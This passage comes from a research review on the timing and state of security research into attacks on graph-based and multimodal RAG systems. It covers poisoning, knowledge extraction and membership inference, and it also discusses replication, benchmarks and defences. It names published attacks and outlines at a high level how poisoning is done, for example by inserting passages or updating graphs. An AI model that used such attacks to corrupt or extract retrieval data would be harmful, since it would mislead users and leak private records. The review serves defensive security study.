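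Jica and colleagues credit a January 2026 paper by Al-Lawati and Wang with the first membership inference attack on multimodal RAG, but MrM had tested such an attack in June 2025. The entries in the table could also change if an earlier preprint is found.

### Possible reasons for the delay

The systems' age and popularity are the explanation that best fits the dates, at least for graphs. Researchers often describe graph-based and multimodal RAG as emerging, but the claim that this caused the delay is an inference. RAG was introduced in 2020, and text poisoning attacks followed more than three years later. Microsoft GraphRAG appeared in April 2024, and Liang and colleagues released their attack on it nine months later, so security research followed Microsoft GraphRAG sooner than it had followed text RAG.

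The timing of security research probably depends more on how popular a type of system is than on how old it is. Mu and colleagues date the rapid growth of RAG to early 2024, when the two text studies appeared. MuRAG, a multimodal system, came out in 2022, more than two years before *MM-POISONRAG*. In 2023, *Think-on-Graph* described an agent that searches a curated graph, but Zhao and colleagues' attack on systems that use such graphs did not appear until July 2025.

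Extracting near-copies of images may also have become feasible only once models improved. Jica and colleagues write that recent generators have made systems that answer with images more practical.

Another possible reason is that text attacks transfer poorly, and new attacks take time to develop. Tran and colleagues come closest to stating this when they note that PoisonedRAG works less well on graphs and that later researchers therefore designed attacks for graphs. But the order of the experiments doesn't fit this explanation. The extraction experiments on graphs and images came after the poisoning experiments, even though they could reuse the two-part query from *The Good and the Bad* and the poisoning experiments needed more new design.

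In Liu and colleagues' targeted test on Enron, a general request for the context leaked only 1 per cent of the retrieved entities. Researchers who tried such a request earlier may have found too little to publish, which would help explain why this research came later, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

The extra work that graphs require is a weaker explanation. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) attributes the wide use of ordinary vector search to its simplicity and efficiency, whereas graph-based RAG needs an explicit graph. The extra work is a particular problem for poisoning experiments. To add one passage to a text store, researchers only need to compute its embedding, but with Microsoft GraphRAG they also have to update the graph and perhaps the community reports.

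The cost of building graphs may have slowed security research, but this is only an inference. Attacks on image stores, which don't need such graphs, came after similar delays. Cost more convincingly explains why many experiments used small graphs.

Xu and colleagues report that researchers have no common system for testing attacks and defences and measure leakage in incompatible units. For example, one study may report the accuracy of membership guesses, while another reports the share of records copied exactly. Xu and colleagues say this makes results hard to compare, but they do not give it as a reason why the research started late.

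The lack of a common benchmark can slow replication, but it doesn't explain why research on text attacks came first, because that research began without one too. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* appeared in May 2025, 15 months after PoisonedRAG. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced a common protocol for extraction attacks and defences in February 2026, two years after *The Good and the Bad*.

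Changes in embedding models don't explain the delay either, because CLIP had been public since 2021 and gave researchers a stable target for more than three years before *Adversarial Hubness*. Attacks on CLIP do go out of date, since newer page retrievers resisted optimised images much better in Shereen and colleagues' tests. Tran and colleagues also list poor transfer between models as a general weakness of RAG attacks. But it is speculation that researchers held back for this reason.

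Finally, a graph written by a language model has no independent correct version to check it against. As with UKPA, this makes damage from poisoning hard to measure. It has little effect on measuring extraction, because researchers can compare the stolen graph with the stored one even if the stored one is inaccurate.

The explanation that the lack of a correct version held researchers back is also an inference, and the dates count against it. If it were true, researchers would probably have attacked curated graphs first, because people have checked many of the relations in them. But Liang and colleagues attacked graphs written by a model six months before Zhao and colleagues attacked curated ones.

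### Is there still a gap in late 2026?

Researchers have published many more attacks on graphs this year. At least four studies introduced them in 2025 and at least nine in 2026, including *GraphSteal*, KEPo and ShadowMerge. Attacks on images show no sign of similar growth, with at least nine studies in 2025 and at least five in 2026. Without a count of text attacks over the same period, these figures can't show whether graph attacks now make up a larger share of all attacks.

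Researchers' claims about what is unexplored have also become narrower. In January 2025, Liang and colleagues described the security of GraphRAG in general as largely unexplored. In August, Liu and colleagues said something similar about its privacy risks. A few months later, Yang and colleagues made the claim only for reconstructing a graph with a limited number of queries. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues still called attacks underexplored, but only those on the path a system follows to collect evidence from its graph.

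Authors have a reason to present their topic as neglected, so these statements are weak evidence of a gap. The claims have narrowed, which is more informative because it suggests that the broader topics are no longer unstudied. Jica and colleagues still made a broad claim about multimodal RAG in October 2026, writing that attack research mostly covers text and that a gap remains in work on the risks of combining several kinds of data.

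Independent replication is still rare. Chen and colleagues rebuilt GRAGPoison and Yingyan He adapted it. Both found much lower success rates than the original study reported, partly because they defined success more strictly. Most of the other graph attacks have had no comparable check.

Research on privacy attacks also depends on a small group of people. Xu and colleagues include four attacks devoted to extraction or membership inference on graphs or images. Suhang Wang of Pennsylvania State University co-wrote three of these studies: the graph extraction studies by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and the image study by Al-Lawati and Wang. Wang also co-wrote the survey by Tran and colleagues. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups, though the overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

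There are still few defences for graph-based and multimodal RAG. Xu and colleagues' collection has three that cover graphs and images, and would have nine or ten if defences covered them in the same proportion as attacks do. The real shortage is probably smaller, because many attack papers also test defences, and the survey counts these papers only as attacks. However, Xu and colleagues found that researchers seldom test any RAG defence against an attacker who knows about it. *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* reports strong results for decoys, but does not test them against such an attacker.

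Evidence from real use is scarce for every kind of store. There is little more of it for text-only RAG than for the others, even though researchers have studied text-only RAG for longer. EchoLeak, the best-known case involving text, has no reported victims.
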